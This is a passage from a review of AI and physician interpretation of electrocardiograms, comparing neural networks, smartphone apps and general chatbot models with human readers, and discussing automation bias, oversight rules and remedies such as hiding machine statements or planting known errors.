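A weak overread could therefore pass its errors into the next generation of software, particularly on tracings that people find difficult. This effect is inferred from how training works and has not been measured. Researchers could test for it by training two networks on the same tracings, one with confirmed reports as labels and the other with blind expert readings. They would need to compare both networks' errors against blind expert readings, because confirmed reports would contain the same errors.

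For some diseases, developers can take the labels from another test. *Pairing cardiac magnetic resonance with electrocardiograms (ECGs) improved artificial intelligence (AI) assessments* (Xi, 2026) summarises work by Ding and colleagues, who trained a network on ECGs paired with MRI scans of the heart. The network detected cardiovascular disease better than networks that analysed only ECGs. Such an independent test is seldom available for heart rhythm.

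### Removing the technician

The most detailed evidence on replacing human readers comes from ambulatory ECG monitors, which patients wear for days or weeks. The heart beats 80,000 to 120,000 times a day, so a two-week recording contains over a million beats. No physician looks at them all. A technician uses software to review the recording and selects episodes for the physician's report.

*Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (Johnson, Zadrozniak and colleagues, 2025) examined what would happen if a neural network did the technician's job. The recordings came from 14,606 American patients, monitored for an average of 14 days between 2016 and 2019. In ordinary clinical work, 167 certified technicians had already annotated them with a conventional program. The researchers ran the recordings through DeepRhythmAI, a group of networks that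 analyzes both the details of each beat and longer trends in heart rate.

An automated script picked 5,235 short strips on which the network, the technicians or both had reported a particular rhythm. Critical arrhythmias made up 2,236 of the strips. Seventeen panels of three readers, mostly cardiologists, annotated the strips beat by beat without knowing what the network or the technicians had reported. The researchers counted an arrhythmia as missed only if the network or the technicians had overlooked every episode in the patient's whole recording.

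The network missed critical arrhythmias in 3.2 of every 1,000 patients, and the technicians missed them in 44.3. The next table shows the results per 1,000 patients for each arrhythmia. The last column shows the share of the network's reports that the panels confirmed.

| Critical arrhythmia | Missed by network | Missed by technicians | False reports, network | False reports, technicians | Network reports confirmed |
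|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, 30 seconds or more | 1.1 | 12.0 | 26.7 | 14.3 | 82.3% |
| Supraventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from above the ventricles), 30 seconds or more | 1.6 | 20.6 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 70.6% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat), 3.5 seconds or more | 0.0 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 2.1 | 65.7% |
| Complete heart block | 0.3 | 3.8 | 7.0 | 1.3 | 51.2% |
| Ventricular tachycardia, 10 seconds or more | 0.1 | 2.5 | 17.7 | 2.2 | 27.2% |

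Nearly half of the technicians' misses were supraventricular tachycardia, which is usually less dangerous than the last three arrhythmias in the table. But the technicians also missed almost half of the patients with complete heart block, while the network missed fewer than 4%.

The network's drawback was false alarms. It produced 12 false positives per 1,000 days of recording, compared with 5 for the technicians. At 14 days per patient, that is about one for every six recordings, compared with one for every 14. Nearly three out of four of the network's reports of ventricular tachycardia were wrong.

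Lund University's *AI is better than humans at analysing long-term ECG recordings* quotes Johnson as describing an algorithm that detects the arrhythmias "that cardiologists then review". Under the researchers' proposal, the network would be the only reader of most of the recording, and a physician would confirm the episodes it selected. The physician could reject a false alarm but could not find an arrhythmia that the network left out.

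The study measured the reports that would reach the physician, but not how well the physician would check them. The table's figures add up to about 91 false reports per 1,000 patients for the network and 38 for the technicians. If physicians corrected 94% of these, as Anh's cardiologists did with machine errors on their own patients' ECGs, about 5 and 2 would remain. If they corrected 53%, as physicians in Swedish primary care did, about 43 and 18 would remain. Both correction rates come from atrial fibrillation on 12-lead ECGs, so they only illustrate the range. Replacing the technicians with the network would prevent about 41 missed arrhythmias per 1,000 patients, and would add about 3 false diagnoses with careful review or about 25 with weak review.

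Some features of the design could have affected the comparison. Any arrhythmia that both the network and the technicians missed would be absent from the results. Counting such cases would lower the sensitivity of both but would not reverse their ranking. The technicians should have had an advantage because they knew each patient's age, sex and reason for monitoring, which the network was not given. But they used one particular program, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a different one might have changed the technicians' results.

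ECG technicians also curated the data the company used to train DeepRhythmAI. The network still outperformed technicians by a wide margin, so a network can exceed the everyday performance of the people who prepare its training data. Judging a 30-second strip is easier than finding it in two weeks of recording, and fatigue does not affect the network.

The study had close ties to Medicalgorithmics, the Polish company that makes both DeepRhythmAI and the device that recorded the ECGs. The company supplied the technology, data curation and statistical analyses, and paid Johnson consulting fees. Three authors were employees and one was a former employee, and company staff wrote the program that selected the strips. But Johnson designed the study before receiving the fees, the steering committee included no employees, and the panels did not know which reader had flagged each strip. These ties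 are not enough reason to dismiss such a large difference in misses, but an independent team should repeat the study, preferably with the physician's review included.

### Twelve-lead ECGs

Evidence on 12-lead ECGs is more scattered. PMcardio, a smartphone app sold in Europe, analyses a photograph of an ECG. *Diagnostic accuracy of the PMcardio smartphone application for artificial intelligence–based interpretation* (Himmelreich and Harskamp, 2023) reports a test of the app on 290 consecutive patients from 11 Dutch general practices, conducted without the manufacturer's involvement. At least two expert readers made the reference diagnosis without seeing the app's results. The app found 34 of the 35 cases of atrial fibrillation or flutter and gave two false alarms.

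The app did much worse on signs of current or past poor blood supply to the heart, finding 14 of 26 cases. Most of the cases it missed were abnormal Q waves, which can be signs of an old heart attack. Himmelreich and Harskamp suggest that the developers may have trained the app on higher-risk patients than those in general practice. A physician who learned to trust the app on atrial fibrillation could be misled about an old heart attack.

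Kassem, Folkes and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, compared the app with 76 doctors and paramedics on only eight tracings. The app had a perfect score, while the clinicians, who were given no clinical information, averaged 67.1%. Their scores ranged from 92.1% on a heart attack in the front wall to 38.2% on a blockage of the left main coronary artery.

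The app's eight correct answers out of eight are compatible with a true accuracy as low as 63% (the lower end of the 95% confidence interval), which is below the clinicians' average. The paper's statistical tests understate this uncertainty because they count the app's single diagnosis of each tracing as 76 correct ones. The tracings also came from a public teaching library, and Kassem and colleagues warn that the developers may have used the same library to train the app. No clinician saw the app's answer before giving a diagnosis, so the study does not show whether the app improves anyone's reading. The app lists several possible diagnoses with different levels of confidence, and the researchers worry that a less experienced reader might act on an unlikely one and call out a catheterisation team unnecessarily.

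Other comparisons also tend to favour the networks. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for detecting cardiac enlargement using electrocardiograms* (Xi, 2026) reports that a model by Zhu and colleagues was on average more sensitive than human readers to enlarged or thickened heart chambers. Higher sensitivity is less impressive if it comes with more false alarms. *Development and evaluation of an artificial intelligence-based electrocardiogram prediction model* describes a network for emergency chest pain that recognised STEMI well but gave many false positives for unstable angina, in which the heart's blood supply is poor but the muscle has not died.

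*Artificial Intelligence-Enabled 8-Channel ECG Diagnosing of Abnormalities with Wide QRS Complexes* compared a network with six physicians who had an average of 3.25 years' experience. Outperforming them would not show that the network could replace a senior cardiologist's overread.

Some evidence also counts against rule-based software. Chiu and colleagues cite studies in working hospitals in which physicians made fewer major edits to neural-network reports than to those from GE's rule-based 12SL program. This may be because the network made fewer errors or because physicians caught fewer of its errors.

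### General-purpose models

The AI models behind chatbots can also read a picture of an ECG, and unlike a specialised network they can explain the diagnosis in fluent prose. Early results were mixed. Burger summarises a 2025 study in which GPT-4o answered a median of 26 out of 50 multiple-choice ECG questions correctly, compared with 41.5 for emergency physicians. GPT-4o is now obsolete, and in practice a physician reads an ECG without a list of possible answers.

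Tests in 2026 used newer models and asked for open-ended interpretations. In *CardioBench*, Li, Bian and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 13 kinds of task based on records from a Shanghai hospital. The models averaged 17.25 out of 100 on reading ECG images, the lowest average for any task, and 86.38 on organising a patient's test reports into a medical record. The ECG score depended heavily on naming specific findings that cardiologists had listed in advance, so a vague answer earned little even if it was not wrong.

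In *Diagnosing as Cardiologists Do*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how many of 2,569 important findings AI models recovered from a German collection of ECGs. The findings included atrial fibrillation, complete heart block and signs of a heart attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recovered 9.6%, GPT-5.4 7.6% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 5.1%. LuminaECG, a much smaller model that they had trained on ECGs with the P, QRS and T waves marked in different colours, recovered 50.8%.

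The general models also made different kinds of mistakes. Between 63% and 72% of the claims by Claude, GPT and the Qwen models were false, while Gemini mostly erred by omission, leaving out 64% of findings. An overreading physician can check an invented finding against the tracing, but an omitted finding isn't in the report to prompt a check.

LuminaECG's developers ran this test themselves, and the scoring may have favoured the model's style of report. ECG-R1 recovered only 1.1% of the critical findings on a different collection, which is surprisingly low for a model built for ECGs. On a separate test with six diagnoses, LuminaECG scored slightly above emergency residents but below cardiology residents and a specialised network from 2020.

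Fluent explanations can make errors harder to catch. *How Well Do Multimodal Models Reason on ECG Signals?* (2026) separates perceiving the features of a tracing from reasoning about what they mean. Models trained directly on ECG signals were often better at perceiving, while Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were better at reasoning. A general model can therefore give a sound medical argument based on a P wave that is not there. *ECG-R1* (2026) describes such output as "plausible but clinically incorrect" and reports that severe hallucinations were widespread. A physician would need to check the claimed waves and intervals against the tracing first, because the quality of the argument does not show whether they exist.

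OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since these tests. The scores show how models performed in the first half of 2026 and may understate what current models can do.

### Diagnoses with no visible sign

A physician can check a neural network's report of atrial fibrillation by looking for P waves, even without knowing how the network reached it, but has no such check when the network reports something cardiologists have never been able to see on an ECG. Chiu and colleagues list several such outputs, including high potassium in the blood, narrowed coronary arteries and the "age" of the heart. Other programs look for a heart that pumps weakly, which physicians normally diagnose with an ultrasound scan.

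Perhaps the clearest example is software that uses a tracing in sinus rhythm to estimate whether the patient has atrial fibrillation at other times. A cardiologist who overreads the tracing will correctly see sinus rhythm, but that neither confirms nor refutes an estimate about the rhythm at other times. Only longer monitoring could do that.

In August 2026, Tempus AI announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared Tempus ECG-PH, software that looks for pulmonary hypertension, or high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs. The condition affects about 1% of people and up to 10% of those over 65. Diagnosing it usually takes an ultrasound scan and a catheter in the right side of the heart, which measures the pressure directly. The software looks for signs of an average pressure above 20 millimetres of mercury and gives a yes-or-no answer.

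According to Hodson (2026), the software is intended only for patients who are at least 40, have symptoms such as breathlessness or chest pain, and have no known pulmonary hypertension. Clinicians should not use it as a stand-alone diagnostic tool, to monitor a patient over time, or on paced rhythms. They should interpret its result alongside the original ECG, the patient's symptoms and history, and other tests.

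An invented example shows why other tests are necessary. Suppose 1,000 eligible patients have the test, 100 of them have pulmonary hypertension, and the software is right for 80% of those who have it and 80% of those who do not:

| | Pulmonary hypertension | No pulmonary hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Software says yes | 80 | 180 |
| Software says no | 20 | 720 |

Of the 260 positive results, only 80 (31%) are right. A physician cannot identify those 80 by looking at the tracings, but can do so with ultrasound scans, followed by catheter measurements where needed.

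Even a skilled and careful physician cannot meaningfully check this kind of output by eye. A physician who deletes a positive result because the tracing looks normal is relying on visual reading, the method the software is meant to improve on. One who signs every positive result without further tests is not checking the results at all.

The physician still has to confirm that the patient meets the conditions on the label, make sure that the rhythm is not paced, and decide which test comes next. If a clinic left the pacing check to a conventional program, the program would miss some paced ECGs that an ordinary overread of the rhythm could catch.

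Negative results are harder to check than positive ones. A positive result leads to a scan that shows whether it was right, but a patient with a negative result may never have one. The 20 missed patients in the example would then go unnoticed, and the only errors the physician would see are the false alarms. A breathless patient may need an ultrasound scan whatever the software reports, but a reassuring negative result might lead a busy clinician to cancel it. A clinic could estimate how many patients the software misses by scanning a random sample of those with negative results.

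An output that nobody can verify by eye can still help patients. Johnson and colleagues cite a 2024 randomised trial by Lin and colleagues in which software used ECGs to identify high-risk hospital patients and alert their physicians. The researchers judged the alerts by what happened to the patients, and fewer died when physicians received them. Medicare's payment for AI analysis of ECGs does not depend on whether the analysis improves patient outcomes.

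### Rhythm reports sent to the wearer

Smartwatches and other consumer devices can report an irregular pulse or a possible arrhythmia directly to the wearer. A physician eventually has to sign the report of a hospital ECG, but the wearer of a watch decides whether a physician ever sees the recording, and may have worried about the result for days before one does.

False alarms are a problem because most wearers are healthy. If 100 of 10,000 wearers have atrial fibrillation and a device wrongly alerts 1% of the others, it produces 99 false alarms and at most 100 correct ones. If the device recorded an ECG, a physician can review it, although it usually shows a single lead. Some devices detect only an irregular pulse and record no ECG. The patient then needs a new recording, which may miss an intermittent arrhythmia.

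Devices also miss cases. The Find-AF 2 Watch trial tested two smartwatches in people who had recently had a stroke. The watches could detect atrial fibrillation, but how often they did so depended largely on how long the episodes lasted and how long the patients wore the watch (Uhe, 2026, *Smart Watches Detect Atrial Fibrillation After Stroke, Sensitivity Depends Episode Duration*). No later review can recover an episode that occurred while the watch was charging. A stroke patient who assumes that no alerts means no atrial fibrillation could miss out on anticoagulants that would help prevent a second stroke.

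Developers are now also using AI to deal with the volume of recordings. In *FDA Clears AI to Fix Wearable ECG Flaws* (November 2026), Yesil reported that the FDA had cleared software that analyses ECGs from wearables, and described clinicians as wasting hours on recordings too noisy to interpret. Such software could save that time, but if it discards a recording as noise, a physician may never learn that it existed.

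Earlier alerts may be accurate without improving care. The University of California, San Francisco is starting a randomised trial in people with high blood pressure, according to its *Can AI Boost A-Fib Detection and Diagnose Over Standard Monitoring?* (2026). The trial compares a home blood pressure monitor that also looks for atrial fibrillation with usual care using a conventional monitor, to find out whether the new monitor shortens the time to a diagnosis. A faster diagnosis would be useful mainly if a physician confirmed it on an ECG before prescribing anticoagulants.

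## Why review weakens, and which remedies have been tested

Physicians may leave machine errors uncorrected for five main reasons. The printed answer may anchor them, or errors may be too rare to keep them alert. They may lack the patient's history, read too many tracings for too little reward, or not read ECGs well enough. All five can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. For example, hiding the machine statement until the physician has read the tracing would reduce anchoring, but it would not help a physician who cannot tell atrial fibrillation from sinus rhythm with extra beats.

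### The printed answer

A reader who starts from a suggestion may look for features that confirm it and stop after finding a few. Skitka and colleagues argued more broadly that automated cues make people less likely to "seek out other diagnostic information" (quoted in *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine).

Of the five explanations, this one has the best evidence in ECG reading, because researchers have randomized whether readers see the computer's text. Tsai's residents agreed with the computer's wrong statements about twice as often when they could see them. It is less clear how the text has this effect. Hillson's physicians finished faster with the reports, which could mean they searched less, but in the Würzburg eye-tracking experiment a written diagnosis barely changed the share of time spent on the relevant segments of the tracing. Grundgeiger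 and colleagues also found no correlation between that share and accuracy. Physicians may therefore look at the ripple of atrial fibrillation and still take it for P waves because they have read "sinus rhythm" on the printout.

According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, automation bias is reportedly strongest when a machine calls a case normal. This bias would matter most for triage ECGs, but the ECG experiments described here have no separate results for ECGs that the machine wrongly called normal.

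### Rare errors

The same paper describes automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. Complacency builds up over many correct machine statements, unlike anchoring, which can affect a physician on the first tracing read with one.

ECG work has the conditions for it. By Poon and colleagues' figures, only about one "sinus rhythm" statement in 96 was wrong among patients without pacemakers, so a physician could sign dozens in a row without meeting an error. Better software would make the errors rarer still. Even so, complacency need not cancel the benefit of better software. If e is the share of statements that are wrong and c is the correction rate, the share of errors left after review is

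errors left = e × (1 − c)

If a program gets 10% of its statements wrong and physicians correct 80% of those errors, 2% of the final statements are wrong. A new program with a 2% error rate would do no worse even if physicians stopped checking it. If they still corrected 40% of its errors, only 1.2% of the final statements would be wrong.

A test of complacency must vary how often the machine is wrong, and no ECG experiment described here did so. Hospital records are ambiguous because correction rates differed widely between the Swedish and Korean studies, although the programs were about equally reliable. The falling edit rate at Cedars-Sinai could also reflect better software or a change of readers.

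The Cedars-Sinai data show no lapse in review outside working hours. Physicians edited 32.0% of ECGs recorded off-hours and 30.4% of the others, calculated from the counts that Chiu and colleagues report. However, these groups are based on when staff recorded the ECGs, and a rested physician may have signed the night's tracings the next morning. Patients at night may also have been sicker, giving physicians more to correct.

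A direct test of complacency would put the same 20 wrong statements into three sets of tracings, with 5%, 20% and 50% of the statements wrong, and assign each reader to one set at random. If complacency matters, readers of the 5% set should catch the fewest errors.

### Missing history

Missing history may be one reason why overreading cardiologists corrected only 72% of machine errors, well below the rate for cardiologists reading their own patients' ECGs. A 2019 experiment in the Netherlands, reported in *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents' Diagnostic Accuracy*, shows how much a history can add. Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues gave 52 cardiology residents twelve ambiguous cases of chest pain, without any machine statements. One group saw the ECG first and the other read the history first. Each resident named the most likely diagnosis, then received the other half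 of the case and answered again.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.49 with the ECG alone and 0.73 with the history alone. With both, the two groups scored 0.74 and 0.75. Residents who already knew the history spent 40 seconds on the ECG, compared with 64 seconds for those who saw the ECG first.

The task was to diagnose the patient, so the history would probably help less with naming a rhythm. The times are more relevant to an overread because they suggest that a short clinical summary could offset some of the time it takes to read.

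A patient's history can also mislead the physician reading the ECG. Tio and colleagues cite experiments by Hatala and colleagues in which physicians read ECGs more accurately when the history pointed to the right diagnosis than when it pointed to a different one. A lack of history also cannot explain most of the errors that treating physicians miss, because they know their patients.

### Long queues and small rewards

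A cardiologist who confirms reports in bulk has little to gain from studying each one. Medicare pays the same fee whether the reading is right or wrong, and the cardiologist may never hear about an error that got through. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports a similar problem outside medicine, in the review of automated decisions about Gmail accounts. Ben Green, a professor at the school who studies human oversight of algorithms, describes the human overseers as being "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

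The explanation is plausible, but there is little direct evidence from ECG reading. At Cedars-Sinai, the eight busiest physicians deleted a larger share of the program's pacemaker terms in the reports they edited than their colleagues did, although some of those deletions may have only changed the wording.

None of the studies described here compared correction rates under different workloads or methods of payment. A hospital whose software records when each report was signed could have experts reread a sample of tracings from the beginning and end of long sessions, without seeing the machine's statements. If the original physicians had corrected a smaller share of the machine's errors at the end, that would be good evidence of fatigue, provided the tracings were equally difficult.

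### Reading skill

A physician also has to be able to recognise the error. Cook and colleagues' 2020 meta-analysis combined 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. According to NEJM Journal Watch's summary, average accuracy in interpreting ECGs was 42% for medical students, 56% for residents, 69% for practising physicians, and 75% for cardiologists and cardiology fellows. Training helped, but median accuracy afterwards was only 67%.

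These figures come from tests, many of them crude. JournalFeed's *How Accurate Is Your ECG Interpretation* notes that most tests had about ten questions, usually written by the researchers for the study, and that the correct answer was usually an expert consensus. With ten questions, a reader whose true accuracy is 75% could score 50% or 100% by chance. Pooling many readers reduces that problem, but the test tracings still do not resemble an ordinary day's work, in which most patients have sinus rhythm.

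Physicians also make errors when reading ECGs in clinical work. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians' readings of 905 ECGs matched those of a cardiologist or the study's expert in 78% of cases, but agreement fell to 66% for major abnormalities. The 2003 review *Competency in interpretation of 12-lead electrocardiograms* found that physicians and software both made frequent errors and that cardiologists disagreed substantially with one another, but that misreadings infrequently harmed patients.

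Limited skill can make deference reasonable. Suppose there are only two possible answers, the machine is right with probability m, the physician with probability a, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

m(1 − a) / [m(1 − a) + a(1 − m)]

The table applies this to three statements. The share of each statement that was right comes from Poon and colleagues' audit for the first two and from GE's test of version 20 for the third. The physician columns show residents and cardiologists, using Cook's averages, and a hypothetical reader who is right 90% of the time.

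| Machine statement | Share right | Machine right in a disagreement, physician 56% accurate | Physician 75% accurate | Physician 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sinus rhythm | 99% | 99% | 97% | 92% |
| Atrial fibrillation | 85% | 82% | 65% | 39% |
| Second- or third-degree block | 18% | 15% | 7% | 2% |

If all errors matter equally, even the best of these readers should usually accept the machine's reading of "sinus rhythm". On "atrial fibrillation", the average cardiologist should still favor the machine's reading, but the 90% reader should not. These figures are rough because physicians and machines often misread the same tracings, and a physician who can point to clear P waves has better evidence than an average score suggests. A missed arrhythmia may also be harmful enough to justify another ECG even when the machine is probably right. But simply telling physicians to trust the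 machine less would make some of them less accurate.

### Have computers eroded the skill?

None of the studies described here shows that computer readings have made physicians worse at reading ECGs, though ECG researchers have raised the possibility. The description of a talk, *Automation Bias and Interpreter Uncertainty when Reading 12-lead Electrocardiograms*, mentions an "automation paradox" in which people lose their skills and vigilance, but it reports no measurement of such a loss.

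The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which physicians working without AI found adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer, in 28.4% of examinations before AI came into routine use and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without a control group, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain some of the drop. Unlike reading an electrocardiogram, colonoscopy requires steering a camera as well as recognising what it shows.

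Low scores on ECG tests do not show that computer interpretation has weakened physicians' reading skills, because the tests do not measure how well the same physicians would have read without years of machine statements. At Cedars-Sinai, physicians with less than 15 years' experience accepted the program's text more often than their seniors. The less experienced physicians may have learned to depend on it in training, or may just have been less confident. Computer interpretation has been common for so long that researchers would struggle to find a comparable group who trained without it. They could still randomise trainees to practise with or without the printed text for several months, then test both groups without it.

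### Oversight as a legal requirement

The overread is an old example of human review, which lawmakers now require for many algorithms. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found that people often cannot do the checking the policies expect, and that the promise of checking lets vendors and agencies avoid responsibility for harm. Green proposes requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit both to public review.

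The ECG evidence only partly supports the first criticism. Physicians in the hospital and primary care studies corrected between 53% and 92% of the machine's errors, so they could do much of the job. Green's demand for evidence fits ECG review better, because an American hospital can follow the overreading recommendation without knowing how many errors its physicians catch.

The European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. Its provision on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to enable the people overseeing it to understand its limitations, interpret its output correctly, override it and "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much.

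The provision does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set its start date at 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act itself, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product safety laws. The law firm Freshfields places AI in medical devices under the later date. A system already on the market by then is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, so a hospital could keep using an older ECG program that the rules do not cover. Systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

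Knowing about automation bias may not do much to reduce it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians even though they had training in AI. All of them had the training, so the trial cannot show whether it reduced the effect. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. With ECGs, the hospital controls much of that context, including the length of the queue and whether the reader sees a clinical history. Article 14 of the Act lets providers specify measures for the user to carry out. For some biometric identification systems, it also requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, but it sets no such rule for medical diagnosis.

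### What imperfect review still catches

Physicians miss many errors, but that is not a reason to abolish the overread. Even the Swedish physicians, who had the lowest correction rate among the hospital and primary care studies, probably prevented some harm. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, a third of the false diagnoses they accepted led to anticoagulants. If the 41 false diagnoses they corrected would have led to prescriptions equally often, their review spared about 14 patients an unnecessary anticoagulant.

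One objection to overreading is that it makes the first reader less careful. Suppose a treating physician reading alone misses 29% of the computer's errors and an overreading cardiologist misses 28%. If the treating physician stopped checking and left it to the cardiologist, the final reports would contain about as many errors as if the treating physician had read alone. But the corrections would arrive later, which could leave the patient worse off. A late overread is therefore safest when the treating physician checks as carefully as they would without a second reader.

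### Reading before seeing the machine's answer

The simplest remedy for anchoring is to hide the computer's interpretation until the physician has recorded a reading. The Mayo Clinic's *CV Podcast* discusses whether clinicians should ever look at the AI interpretation first, but its description mentions no trial.

Several experiments had physicians read the ECG before seeing the computer's output, but did not compare this with the opposite order. Milliken's readers gained 8 points from the computer's report after reading alone, so committing to an answer first did not stop them from benefiting from the report. Reading first did not fully protect physicians from being misled, because cardiologists in the 2026 cardiomyopathy study still changed some right decisions to wrong ones after seeing a neural network's output. A proper test would randomise physicians to read the ECG before or after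 seeing the computer's statements, with the same mix of right and wrong statements in both groups.

Physicians who read the ECG before seeing the machine's statement would probably lose some of the time that these statements save. If the difference is 15 seconds per tracing, as in Hillson's trial, a hospital with 100,000 ECGs a year would need about 420 more hours of physicians' time. Delaying a correct warning of a heart attack could also be dangerous, so emergency alerts would need an exception. Grundgeiger and colleagues suggest showing decision support only on request, and some of their participants said they already interpreted the ECG themselves before considering the computer's suggestion.

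### Several suggestions and guided steps

A list of possible diagnoses might keep a reader from settling on one too early. The Brno fellows did better with four suggestions than with none, but their list always included the correct diagnosis, which no real program can guarantee.

Cairns, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*, tested a system without that guarantee. It led the reader through the tracing with questions about its waves, intervals and segments, then listed every diagnosis for which the answers met at least half of the criteria. The software did not analyse the signal itself, so a reader who overlooked a P wave would get suggestions based on that mistake.

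The experiment collected 375 readings from 49 people, including junior doctors, students and conference delegates. They were right in 42.6% of readings made the usual way and 51.4% of those made with the system, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). The system prompted readers to check for misplaced leads, but they became no better at detecting them.

Cairns and colleagues break down 139 of the guided readings by the number of suggestions. The right diagnosis was on the list in 53 of them (38%). Cairns and colleagues highlight that readers were right 70% of the time with seven suggestions, but that figure comes from only ten readings. With eight suggestions, readers were right in two of eight readings.

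Guided readings also took much longer, averaging 630 seconds compared with 109 for ordinary ones. At 100,000 ECGs a year, the difference would come to about 14,500 hours. Readers sped up by about 130 seconds as they got used to the system, but it would still be far too slow for routine reading. It might suit teaching or a few difficult tracings. A short checklist after an ordinary reading could be more practical, and Tio and colleagues cite experiments in which verifying a first ECG interpretation improved diagnostic decisions.

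### Marking the waves

A program could also mark the waves on which it based its diagnosis. If it reported sinus rhythm and highlighted the supposed P waves, a physician could see at once if one was noise.

In the Würzburg experiment, the physicians spent 50% of their viewing time on the relevant segments when these were marked, compared with 31% on an unmarked tracing. But their accuracy did not improve significantly.

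Many of the physicians found the markings distracting and hard to ignore, and some said the markings disrupted their usual way of reading. On a five-point scale, their sense of autonomy averaged 2.9 with markings and 3.5 without help. Fourteen of the 23 preferred the written diagnosis, and four or five preferred the markings (the paper's text and table give different counts). Those who liked the markings said they allowed a quick and independent assessment. All the markings were correct, so the experiment could not show whether markings help physicians catch an error or just draw their attention to the wrong place.

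### Stated uncertainty and planted errors

A printout could show how often each type of statement is correct, so physicians would know to be more suspicious of a report of heart block than of sinus rhythm. This would add almost no reading time. None of the ECG experiments described here tested whether physicians correct more errors when they see such a figure.

The figure would have to be calculated for local patients, because it depends on how common the condition is among them. In Poon and colleagues' audit, where about 6% of patients had atrial fibrillation, about 85% of the program's "atrial fibrillation" statements were right. With the same error rates in a screening clinic where 1% of patients had it, only about 45% would be right. A high figure could also encourage complacency, especially when the program reports sinus rhythm.

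Planting reports with known errors in the overreading queue would make errors less rare and measure how often cardiologists correct them. None of the studies described here tested this on ECGs either. If one report in 50 were planted, a cardiologist who signed 5,000 reports a year would see 100 planted ones, enough to measure a correction rate of 72% to within about 9 points. This would add about 2% to the cardiologist's reading. The hospital should use old tracings under invented names, so that no false report could reach a real patient's file, and tell its cardiologists about the programme in advance. They might still resent it, particularly if managers used the results to rank them.

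### Experts for the risky categories

A hospital could send experts only the tracings the program is most likely to have misread. In the audit by Poon and colleagues, if experts had read only the ECGs from patients with pacemakers and any others on which the program reported something other than sinus rhythm, they would have read about 730 of the 4,297 tracings, or 17%. Leaving aside mistakes about extra beats in patients without pacemakers, those tracings contained about 371 of the 408 rhythm errors, or 91%.

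About half of the tracings in the experts' queue would then contain an error, compared with a tenth when they read everything. If rare errors make readers complacent, the higher error rate should also help them catch more errors. The hospital would have to identify pacemaker patients from their records, because the program missed some paced rhythms.

The drawback is that no expert would see the 37 or so abnormal rhythms that the program labeled sinus. The selection also does not account for heart attacks, so the dispute over delaying review of "normal" triage ECGs applies here too.

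Mammography offers a model for testing such a change. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. AI support cut the reading workload by 44% and raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The number of cancers that surfaced between screening rounds in the AI group stayed within the trial's safety margin. An ECG trial would similarly have to follow the patients whose tracings no expert read and count their strokes and heart attacks.
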